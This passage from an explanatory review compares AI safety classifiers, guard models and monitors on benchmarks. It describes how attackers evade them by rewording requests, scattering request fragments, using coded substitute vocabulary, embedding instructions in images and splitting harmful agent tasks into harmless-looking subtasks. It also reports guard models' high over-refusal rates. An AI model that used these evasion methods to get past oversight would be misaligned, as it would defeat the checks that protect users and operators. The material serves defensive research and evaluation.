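| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 60.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 3.4 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 51.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

ShieldGemma catches about half of the cybersecurity violations and almost none in finance or law. A bank that relied on it alone would have practically no protection against the violations in the finance set, which include fraud and insider trading.

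Llama Guard 2 has high recall in finance and law, but its F1 scores there are only 65 and 62. Since about half of the examples are harmless, those scores imply false-positive rates of roughly 70 percent in finance and 90 percent in law. A guard model used outside its usual domains can therefore also fail by flagging most harmless content, which recall doesn't measure.

Updates to a guardrail can improve detection in the developer's own categories while weakening it elsewhere. Meta owns both Llama Guard and Instagram, and the average F1 score on Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth. Yet recall on data protection fell from 60 percent in version 2 to 3 percent in version 4. Within Instagram's rules, F1 averaged over all the guardrails was 0.72 for hate speech but 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity.

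Sometimes a model detects that a conversation is unsafe but can't assign it the right category from another organization's list. Before retraining, Llama Guard 3 classified 70 percent of GuardZoo's conversations correctly as safe or unsafe, but its macro F1 for naming the category was under 4 percent. Retraining on GuardZoo's labels raised these figures to 88 and 69 percent. *ThinkGuard* (2025) points out different labeling problems in other models: the guard model WildGuard gives only a safe or unsafe verdict, and GPT-4o sometimes adds an unrelated category such as human trafficking.

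One response is to define many more categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model that checks prompts against a written policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. Earlier open guard models had roughly 9 to 14 categories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmful prompts and benign ones with the same topic and vocabulary, so that the model would learn to distinguish prompts by intent instead of keywords. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks, higher than open guard models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because HaloGuard is a single network, this result supports detailed policies and training data more than separate detectors.

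Even a longer list of categories has a boundary, and organizations will disagree about where to draw it. Astroware examined the model's remaining apparent misses and attributed most of them to wrong labels in the benchmarks. That may be right, but a prompt that one policy forbids and another allows would also look like a wrong label.

### The wrong expert

RouteGuard's router can fail to send a harmful conversation to a suitable expert even when one exists. If it sends the conversation with the agent that deletes emails only to the cyber expert, that expert correctly returns "none" because the conversation contains no violation in its domain. The system then labels the conversation safe, and its output looks the same as a correct verdict on a harmless conversation.

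Mo and colleagues do not report how often their router picks the wrong expert, but they compare routers while keeping the experts the same, which gives some idea of how much routing errors reduce accuracy. With its own router, RouteGuard classified conversations as safe or unsafe with 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 78 to 80 percent with three conventional routers and 71 percent with the weakest router, which assigns each conversation to the domains of the most similar conversations in its training data.

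On conversations from unfamiliar sources, accuracy understates how much the choice of router matters. With identical experts, the weakest router reached 79.5 percent accuracy and RouteGuard's reached 87.1, but their F1 scores for unsafe conversations were 29 and 66. Together, these figures imply that the system caught only about a third as many harmful conversations with the weakest router as with RouteGuard's.

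Overlap between categories gives some protection here too. The smart-lock conversation belongs to three domains, and a single correct expert is enough for an unsafe verdict. Conversations are most exposed when they belong to one domain but look as if they belong to another. An operator could avoid routing errors by running all five experts on every conversation, but this would use more compute and, under the union rule, produce more false positives.

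### What rewording does to different detectors

Rewording a request can change which detectors catch it. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) took 125 harmful requests, sorted them into 14 kinds of cyberattack and generated 912 reworded versions of each. They ran three of Meta's classifiers on the plain and reworded versions: two sizes of Prompt Guard, which detects jailbreak phrasing, and Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content.

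| Share flagged (percent) | Plain | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 32 | 62 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 | 60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85 | 53 |

The rewording made Llama Guard less likely to flag the requests as harmful but made Prompt Guard more likely to flag them as jailbreaks. A service that uses only one of these classifiers will miss some requests that the other would catch, though even Prompt Guard missed about four in ten reworded requests.

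The results by category are less reliable. The smaller Prompt Guard flagged fewer reworded requests than plain ones in 5 of the 14 categories, while Llama Guard did so in all 14. But those five categories rest on only about ten of the original requests, and one contains two prompts. Hossain and colleagues name privilege escalation (gaining more access to a computer than one is allowed) as a category where rewording hides intent, but in their counts the reworded requests were flagged more often, at 646 of 912, compared with none of the plain ones. The 912 plain entries appear to be a single request counted 912 times.

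The experiment doesn't test splitting across categories, because each reworded request keeps its original aim and category. Many services would put all 14 kinds of cyberattack under one detector anyway.

### One general-purpose model for every harm

If the divisions between detectors cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to have one capable language model judge everything. Mariaccia and colleagues tested this in early 2025. They gave six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. They compared these models with five specialized products: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, LLM Guard, LangKit and an earlier Prompt Guard. The test set had 330 plain harmful prompts (30 in each category), benign prompts, and more than 4,000 jailbreak versions of harmful prompts.

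The main score gives half its weight to avoiding false positives and a quarter each to catching plain and disguised harmful prompts. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.93, and NeMo led the specialized systems with 0.82. NeMo used a general model too, the older GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4 helped label the test data, which may have given it a slight advantage, though humans reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

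LLM Guard scored 0.70, but a system that never flags anything would score 0.50. It caught about 80 percent of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful prompts. (The paper's ranking table seems to have these two columns swapped, judging by its results for each category.) Mariaccia and colleagues included some tools built only for jailbreaks because a real misuse filter must handle a wide range of threats. That is reasonable for someone choosing a single filter, but LLM Guard's near-zero result shows a category the tool doesn't cover, and is weak evidence that specialized training makes detectors worse at their own job.

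General models also had gaps, though all six caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Lakera caught 63 percent of those requests, and Llama Guard 4, which the group tested only on plain prompts, caught 70 percent. In the "expert advice" category, the general models caught between 3 and 30 percent, while Lakera caught 43 percent and Llama Guard 47 percent. This category presumably covers advice that should come from a licensed professional. Few people would call such a question harmful unless a policy classified it that way, and the instruction to the general models included no policy.

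Waibl and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer systems and found more mixed results. Each cell shows the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Task (percent) | Specialized detector | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B: 94.9 / 0.0 | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5 / 0.3 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B: 95.8 / 0.0 | GPT-5.2: 95.4 / 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3 / 81.9 | GPT-5.2: 90.5 / 15.9 |
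| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1 / 0.3 | All: at most 69.2 detected |

The leading specialized and general systems did not differ significantly in detecting ordinary harmful content, and the typical specialized system was about five times faster. General models did clearly better on jailbreaks because the specialized detectors reacted to suspicious phrasing. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues count these flags as errors, but an operator who wants to block jailbreak phrasing whatever its purpose would judge Lakera's result less harshly.

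The prompt-injection result has a similar explanation to the expert-advice result. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether the text was harmful, but an injected instruction may ask for something harmless. They acknowledge that asking about injection might narrow the gap. The instruction given to a general model therefore works much like a list of categories, and the model can miss harms outside it.

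These findings are compatible with the small advantage of RouteGuard's specialists. Mo and colleagues compared their experts with single guard models trained on the same labels, not with general-purpose models. The experts' advantage was largest in agent safety, where the right verdict depends on special rules, and in naming the harm, which neither BELLS benchmark scores. Mariaccia and colleagues tested off-the-shelf products, some of them on tasks they were not built for. Specialized detectors have also improved since then. The best in *BELLS-O* are language models with further training, so they combine some general ability with a specific policy.

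More capable general models may not catch many more attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared models within the same family and found that newer or larger ones mostly raised fewer false alarms on jailbreak-style prompts. In three of the six comparisons, the newer or larger model also caught fewer attacks. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the latest, so the pattern may have changed.

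An operator could use both kinds of detector, sending every request to Qwen3Guard and forwarding only the 5 percent it classified least confidently to gpt-oss-120b. In the test, Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72, so the average delay would be about 0.23 seconds. The general model could then judge borderline requests, like the newsletter, as a whole. But it would never receive a request that the first detector confidently approved because the harm was missing from Qwen3Guard's policy. To find such gaps, the operator would also need to send the general model a random sample of approved requests.

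## Harms visible only when two inputs, or a question and its answer, are read together

Services can also use separate classifiers for text and images, or for prompts and answers. They can then miss a harm that is visible only when the two are read together.

### Pictures and captions

In an early test case, *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a set of 10,000 memes (pictures with a line of text on top) and tested how well classifiers could pick out the hateful ones. They explain the design with a meme that is only rude, to avoid printing real hate speech.

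| | Picture of a skunk | Picture of roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | Mean | Harmless |
| "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless | Harmless |

For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a new picture and a new caption that would each make it harmless. Kiela and colleagues call these replacements "benign confounders". If both exist, neither the original picture nor the original caption is hateful by itself.

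With the newspaper's cut-up prize pictures, two of the four combinations revealed a solution. Here only one of the four is harmful, so a caption detector could catch the insult by flagging "love the way you smell today" every time it appears, but this would also block the compliment.

Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy (percent) |
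|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7 |
| Caption only | 62.8 |
| Both separately, with the two scores averaged | 63.2 |
| Both together, best model | 69.5 |
| Both together, trained people | 84.7 |

Averaging the separate image and caption scores added 0.4 points to the caption detector's result, less than the variation between training runs. Reading the image and caption together added almost seven points. The caption detector beats guessing partly because in one test meme in ten, one half is hateful on its own, and that half is nearly always the caption.

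Specialized classifiers have improved slowly since then. *MemeTAG* (2026) reports 74.1 percent on Hateful Memes, still about ten points below the human annotators of 2020. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading general models from April 2026 on 354 memes from another dataset, HarMeme. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 78.8 percent right. Stronger models have come out since. Perfect scores are unlikely, though, because people often disagree about what is hateful.

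In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of harms with 8,187 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a message. People rated the photograph, the message and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One pair combines a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Each half is innocent, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide.

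Models labeled about 90 percent of the pairs correctly when both halves were unsafe, but only between 20 and 55 percent when both halves were safe and the pair was unsafe. Some of those errors were mild, since calling an unsafe pair "borderline" also counted as wrong. But in 34 percent of all errors on pairs, the model had rated both halves correctly and failed only at combining them.

The models also made the opposite mistake and tended to label a harmless pair unsafe if either half looked unsafe. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the best models reached an F1 of 74.6, while people reached 91. Telling the models to assess the picture, then the text, then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 on the three-label task from 46 to 54 but did not raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models in this comparison are now more than a year old.

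Some of the difficulty comes from splitting the content between a picture and a question. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to rewrite each picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. The 16 models tested generally did worse on the picture-and-question version than on the sentence. They did not score well on the sentences either, so they also missed harm that was implicit in plain text.

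### Tests that one half can solve

A high score on a benchmark of pairs doesn't prove that a detector combined the two halves of each pair. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports that in one part of the MSSBench benchmark, the size of the image file predicts the label with 82.3 percent accuracy, which matches or beats six of seven commercial models. After the researchers corrected the images, predicting from file size did no better than chance.

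In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that each of five public benchmarks contains a shortcut that uses only the picture or only the text. They then built a test that no such shortcut can solve. Each group of test cases combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. For example, serving spoiled food is unsafe, but describing it or serving fresh food is fine. A detector given only the picture can't distinguish the two requests about spoiled food, so it can rank the unsafe one first in at most half of the groups.

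When Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, read the picture and the request together, a probe on its internal activations ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8 percent of groups. When the model read them separately, a probe trained on the two sets of activations side by side still reached 93.0 percent. For a smaller model, the figures were 93.0 percent when it read them together and 85.9 percent when it read them separately.

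So in this test most of the benefit remains even if the halves are combined only at the last step. Such a probe adds a score for the picture to a score for the request, which is enough when harm requires two general properties, a hazardous scene and a request to act. Adding scores can't work for the cut-up prize pictures. The two solutions consist of the same four halves as the two harmless pairs, so the solutions' scores add up to the same total as the harmless pairs' scores, and the solutions can't both score higher than both harmless pairs. Memes may be closer to that case, since a picture of a skunk is hateful only with a particular caption. That would explain why averaging gained so little in 2020.

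The 95.8 percent probably overstates how well such a probe would work in practice. The groups come from the part of MSSBench with the telltale file sizes, and the requests to describe come from only eight templates. A probe could therefore combine a shortcut in the pictures with one in the wording. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained probes on one public benchmark and applied them to another. Harmful cases outscored harmless ones between 48 and 67 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent.

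### What a picture changes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, measured how models respond to harmful requests when one part of the request varies at a time. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction, typed or as text inside an image. They gave all 16,320 combinations to each of 16 models. GPT-5 graded the responses, counting an attack as successful if the tested model gave substantive help.

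| Change | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Different framing, same aim | Over 40 points between the best and worst framing |
| Relevant picture instead of none | 8 to 13 points higher |
| Blank, noise or nature picture instead of none | 1 to 2 points higher |
| Instruction inside an image instead of typed | 10 points lower |

A picture therefore matters mainly for what it means. Pictures suggesting that the user had permission raised the success rate the most. Putting the instruction inside an image lowered the success rate on average. Misreading explains little of this drop, because a gap of more than eight points remained after the researchers excluded cases that models had misunderstood. However, switching between typed and pictured instructions changed one model's success rate by 50 points and several others' by less than two.

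For 14 of the 16 models, success varied more between aims than between framings, although Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant factor. This is partly because the highest and lowest success rates among 272 aims will usually be further apart than those among six framings. Average success rates also varied widely between models, from 2 percent for GPT-5 to 78 percent for GLM-4.6V.

These attacks are only partly compositional, because the typed request is harmful even without the picture and a text detector might catch it. A text detector cannot catch a request placed inside the image.

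### The price of supplying the missing half

One remedy is to transcribe the image and give the text to the guard model. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five guard models. Four read only text and blocked none of the harmful requests that arrived as images. After transcription, they blocked 67 to 90 percent.

The table shows how much transcription raised each guard's blocking rate when it protected the open model Qwen2.5-VL.

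| Guard model | Harmful images (points) | Harmless images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (already reads images) | +17 | +28 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard block most of the harmless images when given transcriptions of them. Llama Guard 3 gains almost as much protection from transcription but blocks about an eighth as many harmless images, so the number of false positives depends more on the guard than on the transcription.

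An attacker can also choose among disguises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested five text disguises and six image disguises, and counted a harmful request as successful if any of the eleven worked. With a guard alone, the average disguise succeeded 17 to 20 percent of the time, but at least one worked for 66 percent or more of the requests. A service that tests disguises one at a time could underestimate an attacker's success rate about fourfold.

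The table includes results for two layers of repair. The first transcribes any image and restates the request in plain words before the guard reads it. The second also has the guard read the text from before the restatement. Each cell gives the attack success rate over all eleven disguises, then the share of harmless requests the system refused.

| Defense (percent) | With WildGuard | With Llama Guard 3 |
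|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 77 / 48 | 66 / 29 |
| First layer added | 68 / 62 | 78 / 33 |
| Both layers added | 43 / 83 | 49 / 36 |

Without any guard, the figures were 89 and 26. The first layer made Llama Guard 3 worse because restating a request can remove the signs the guard relies on. With both layers, WildGuard stopped more attacks, but the system refused five of every six harmless requests. No combination of the five guards, two protected models and three setups brought attack success down to 40 percent while refusing fewer than 70 percent of harmless requests. Adding an unrelated defense to one combination lowered attack success to 30 percent, but refusals stayed at 84 percent.

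Refusals would be rarer in ordinary use, because the harmless requests come from a benchmark of innocent prompts chosen to look harmful. The unguarded model already refused a quarter of them. Both protected models are small and open. Individual figures moved by up to 10 points when the researchers repeated the experiment, so the evidence is stronger for the overall trade-off, which appeared with both models, than for any one figure. All five guards judged only the request, but a successful attack must produce a harmful answer, which another detector could read.

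### Why separate prompt and answer classifiers missed attacks

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked prompts and answers separately. An input classifier read the prompt, and an output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, without the prompt. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased compute use by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

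*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. In the first, attackers split a request into pieces and scattered them through a long, otherwise harmless prompt. The main model had instructions to reassemble the pieces, but the input classifier had to find them and recognize that they belonged together.

In the second, the answer used substitute vocabulary. Suppose the cheating crossword reader and the newspaper's assistant agree in the prompt that dishes will stand for crossword answers. The assistant then replies with what looks like a dinner menu. The menu alone gives an output classifier no sign of cheating, because the key to the code is in the prompt. Some disguises don't depend on the prompt, and an output classifier can learn to recognize those from the output alone.

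Disguise can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Its score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. Each question has four choices, so the lower score is only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model remained considerably more capable under the other attack, and the researchers worry that attackers could find disguises that lower the score even less.

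### Reading the exchange as it happens

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's version works as follows.

1. It reads the prompt before the main model starts to answer, as an input classifier would.
2. As the main model writes, the classifier repeatedly checks the latest batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context of the whole conversation so far.
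3. If its score passes the threshold at any point, the service stops the answer.

Reading the question and answer together helps against scattered requests because the answer often reassembles the pieces in forms that resemble the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. It helps against substitute vocabulary because the classifier sees both the substitute words and what they stand for. Anthropic's existing input classifier, a retrained version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well without a special training method when it read the answers too. It replaced the separate input and output classifiers but needed 50 percent more compute than the two combined, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

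To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a field. The testers had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was a little under half as high, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. The separate classifiers also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference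 matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The exchange classifier also did better against the most serious attacks, those that got answers to all eight questions. Four such attacks succeeded against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work by the testers' own estimates, and one succeeded against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

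### Cascades and probes

Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needs by using a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small one flags. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the operator can set that classifier's threshold low.

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. An average exchange therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43, times as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so to save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

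A probe comes close, because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. At each token t, it calculates

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. For one example open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

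Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph, but only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph toward 0.5, since it appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

- They averaged the raw scores (before σ) over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger the probe.
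- They weighted each token's error by the exponential of its averaged score. A token that scores 3 counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one that scores −2.

The second change penalizes the probe only slightly for scoring the harmless paragraph as harmless, but heavily for raising a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two together did better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that different kinds of safeguard are less likely to miss the same cases.

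The production system runs the probe first and escalates suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, much like the two-stage cyber defense around Claude Fable. An escalated exchange's final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it affect users, and the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the compute per exchange falls from 0.43 of a full classifier's with the cascade to about 0.055, which roughly matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

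| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The production system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38 percent. The drop is about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the table, a newer implementation of the same design, which refused 0.073 percent. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused even less. The cost saving is much clearer, although part of it comes from more efficient software and newer models.

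In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, after 30 hours of work. One vulnerability is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and that rate could plausibly be higher than the one measured for the separate classifiers. The three systems that read questions and answers together had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in this direction less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic also changed the bounties and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference.

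No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak that got the production system to answer all eight questions. No tester found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence that the production system would withstand similar experts.

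## Harms spread over the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent's task

An exchange classifier can stop a harmful answer, but some attackers can cause harm that builds up over many exchanges that are each acceptable. This harm builds up differently in chats than in agents' tasks.

In a chat, the attacker can escalate gradually. Crescendo, a 2024 attack, starts with innocuous requests and reaches harmful content only after the conversation has built enough shared context, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). The attack depends on the model's memory of earlier turns, so one transcript contains all the evidence.

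When the model is an agent, the attacker can split a task into subtasks and request them in separate conversations. The crossword reader could ask the newspaper's agent to save some hints in a file today, then ask it in a new conversation tomorrow to complete whatever grid is in that file. The file connects the two steps, and neither transcript shows the whole plan.

### Agents that refuse the whole task but complete the parts

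DecompBench tests attacks on agents. Kothamasu and colleagues wanted tasks that are harmful as a whole, need several dependent steps, and can be split into subtasks that look harmless. Guard models almost always label these subtasks benign. They also wanted the tasks to be too hard for a weak model without safety training, because an attacker could give such a model an easier task without splitting it.

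1. They cataloged 335 neutral actions that an agent can take in a simulated office, such as querying a database, posting a message or editing a file.
2. They wrote 101 task templates by hand in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with evidence. Each template is a graph whose arrows show which steps depend on the results of others.
3. Software filled each step with a suitable action and removed duplicates. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected combinations with no plausible counterpart in real life.
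4. GPT-4o described each task in ordinary language, stating only the final aim and naming specific files, tables and people. The researchers checked all the tasks by hand and kept 253.

A neutral action such as "send a file" can become harmful once it has a target, as in "send Sunday's solutions to a contestant". GPT-4o therefore also had to rewrite each task as three to nine subtasks that each look acceptable on their own.

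Kothamasu and colleagues gave seven agents each task whole and then as separate subtasks. They cleared the conversation history after every subtask, so only changes to the simulated office carried over between steps. An attack counted as successful if the office ended up in the state the attacker wanted. About three-quarters of the checks for this used fixed rules, such as looking for a particular row in a database, and the rest used GPT-4o as a judge.

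| Percent of tasks | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3 to 96.4 | 5.5 to 16.6 |
| Fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8 | 42.7 to 68.3 |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 32.0 |

A task counts as refused if any one of its subtasks is refused. Assuming six subtasks and independent refusals, each of the six agents refuses about 1 to 3 percent of subtasks. Guard models flag the subtasks at a similar rate, so the agents' safety training adds little protection here. It could hardly add more, because an agent without history has the same information as a stateless detector. DecompBench doesn't show whether an agent that remembered the earlier subtasks would refuse.

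Agents failed to complete split tasks mostly because they made mistakes. Refusals account for 3 to 32 percent of these failures, depending on the agent. Better agents might therefore complete more split tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. A small Llama model modified to remove its refusals accepted every whole task but completed none, so splitting a task benefits an attacker by getting a stronger model to help.

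Refusal rates also depend on how a benchmark splits its tasks. Agents refused 2 to 6 percent of split tasks in DecompBench, but 7 to 24 percent in MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. Tasks that weren't designed to be split probably leave more clues to the harm in their parts.

### Showing a guard model every step

If each step looks harmless, an operator can try giving the guard model all the steps at once. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHazard* on 2,653 tasks for agents that use files, terminals and browsers. Most of the tasks embed a harmful aim in routine work such as debugging or maintaining old code. They gave four guard models a description of the first step, then of the first two steps, and so on.

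| Percent flagged | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.11 | 11.61 | 22.04 | 27.03 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.30 | 5.28 | 11.46 | 16.59 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.36 | 3.58 | 9.52 | 15.30 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.87 | 3.51 | 10.32 | 16.21 |

Even with every step in view, the best guard model missed 73 percent of the tasks. More text therefore doesn't by itself produce a judgment about the whole. Some of the increase may not even come from combining steps, since a later step can be more suspicious in itself. (Llama Guard 3 flagged 35 percent at four steps, but only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps contribute to that figure.)

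The three sizes of Qwen3Guard score almost the same, and Feng and colleagues conclude that training data limits them more than model size does. A guard model trained mainly on single prompts and answers gets few examples of harm that builds up over several steps. Missing harm categories probably limit the models too. One of the benchmark's ten attack strategies states the harmful aim openly, but a general list of harms may not cover aims such as wasting computing resources or extracting an agent's hidden instructions. All the tasks are harmful, so the benchmark can't measure how many ordinary maintenance jobs the guard models would flag.

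The guard models read only descriptions of the work, but the agent's actions reveal more. Gemini 3 Flash judged one model's actions on the tasks in an agent program called OpenClaw, and found harm in 30 percent of runs after the first step and in 64 percent by the end. However, Gemini had information about each attack's aim that a monitor in live use would lack.

### Rereading the conversation after every message

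A general-purpose model may do better than a guard model if it is told to assess the conversation as a whole. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2025 and tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks that they split into subtasks and had people check. Pramod and colleagues later reran the monitor.

1. When a user's message or the output of a tool arrives, the monitor adds it to a list of all the earlier ones. It leaves out the agent's own replies.
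2. A language model reads the whole list and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal.
3. The service acts if the estimate passes a threshold.

Averaging the scores of individual turns doesn't capture evidence that builds up over a conversation. If six turns each score 0.2, the average is still 0.2, and more turns with the same score won't raise it. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that such averages are inherently insufficient.

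Chen and colleagues wrote nine versions of the instructions. In the simplest, the model gives only a probability. Three others add a list of harm categories, eight worked examples of split questions, or eight examples of split agent tasks. Each of these four versions also has a variant in which the model reasons first. In the ninth, the model lists up to five hypotheses about what the user wants, gives each a probability of harm, and reports the highest probability.

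Pramod and colleagues compared the prompts on 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, a second version of each with harmless requests mixed in, and harmless counterparts. They report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUC was 0.945 for the plain prompt and 0.960 for the hypothesis prompt. At a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent, the monitor caught 94 percent of attacks with the plain prompt and 93 percent with the hypothesis prompt. Some more elaborate prompts did worse. With each of the four versions that included worked examples, the monitor gave the maximum score to between 10 and 31 percent of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within the 10 percent limit.

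A monitor that read only the agent's latest message had an AUC of 0.90. Individual steps in these transcripts therefore contain a lot of evidence, unlike the subtasks in DecompBench. Gemma wrote the agent's side of every conversation with the harmful aim in its instructions, so the messages might have contained clues to that aim. But when the researchers rewrote 50 conversations without the aim in the instructions, the results of a monitor that read the whole conversation barely changed.

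Rereading is expensive. If all messages are equally long, a stateless monitor reads n messages over a conversation, while a cumulative one reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

For the crossword reader's thirty questions, the monitor reads 465 questions in total instead of 30, or 15.5 times as much text. Asking the monitor to reason step by step makes it write at least ten times as much. An operator can save money by checking less often or by using a cheaper model. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, cumulative monitors still had an AUC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

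An attacker may also mix in unrelated harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues found that these make a split task harder to recognize. When Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between the steps of each attack, recall with Gemma fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. But those conversations still consisted mostly of the attack, so the result is weak evidence about attacks spread over weeks of ordinary work.

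### Finding the answer that completes the harm

Chen and colleagues' monitor does not read the agent's replies, which determine how much an attacker learns. For example, a reader who asks about 4 down in a crossword might get a hint, "think of wading birds", or the answer, "heron". The same thirty questions could get the reader thirty vague hints or a finished crossword.

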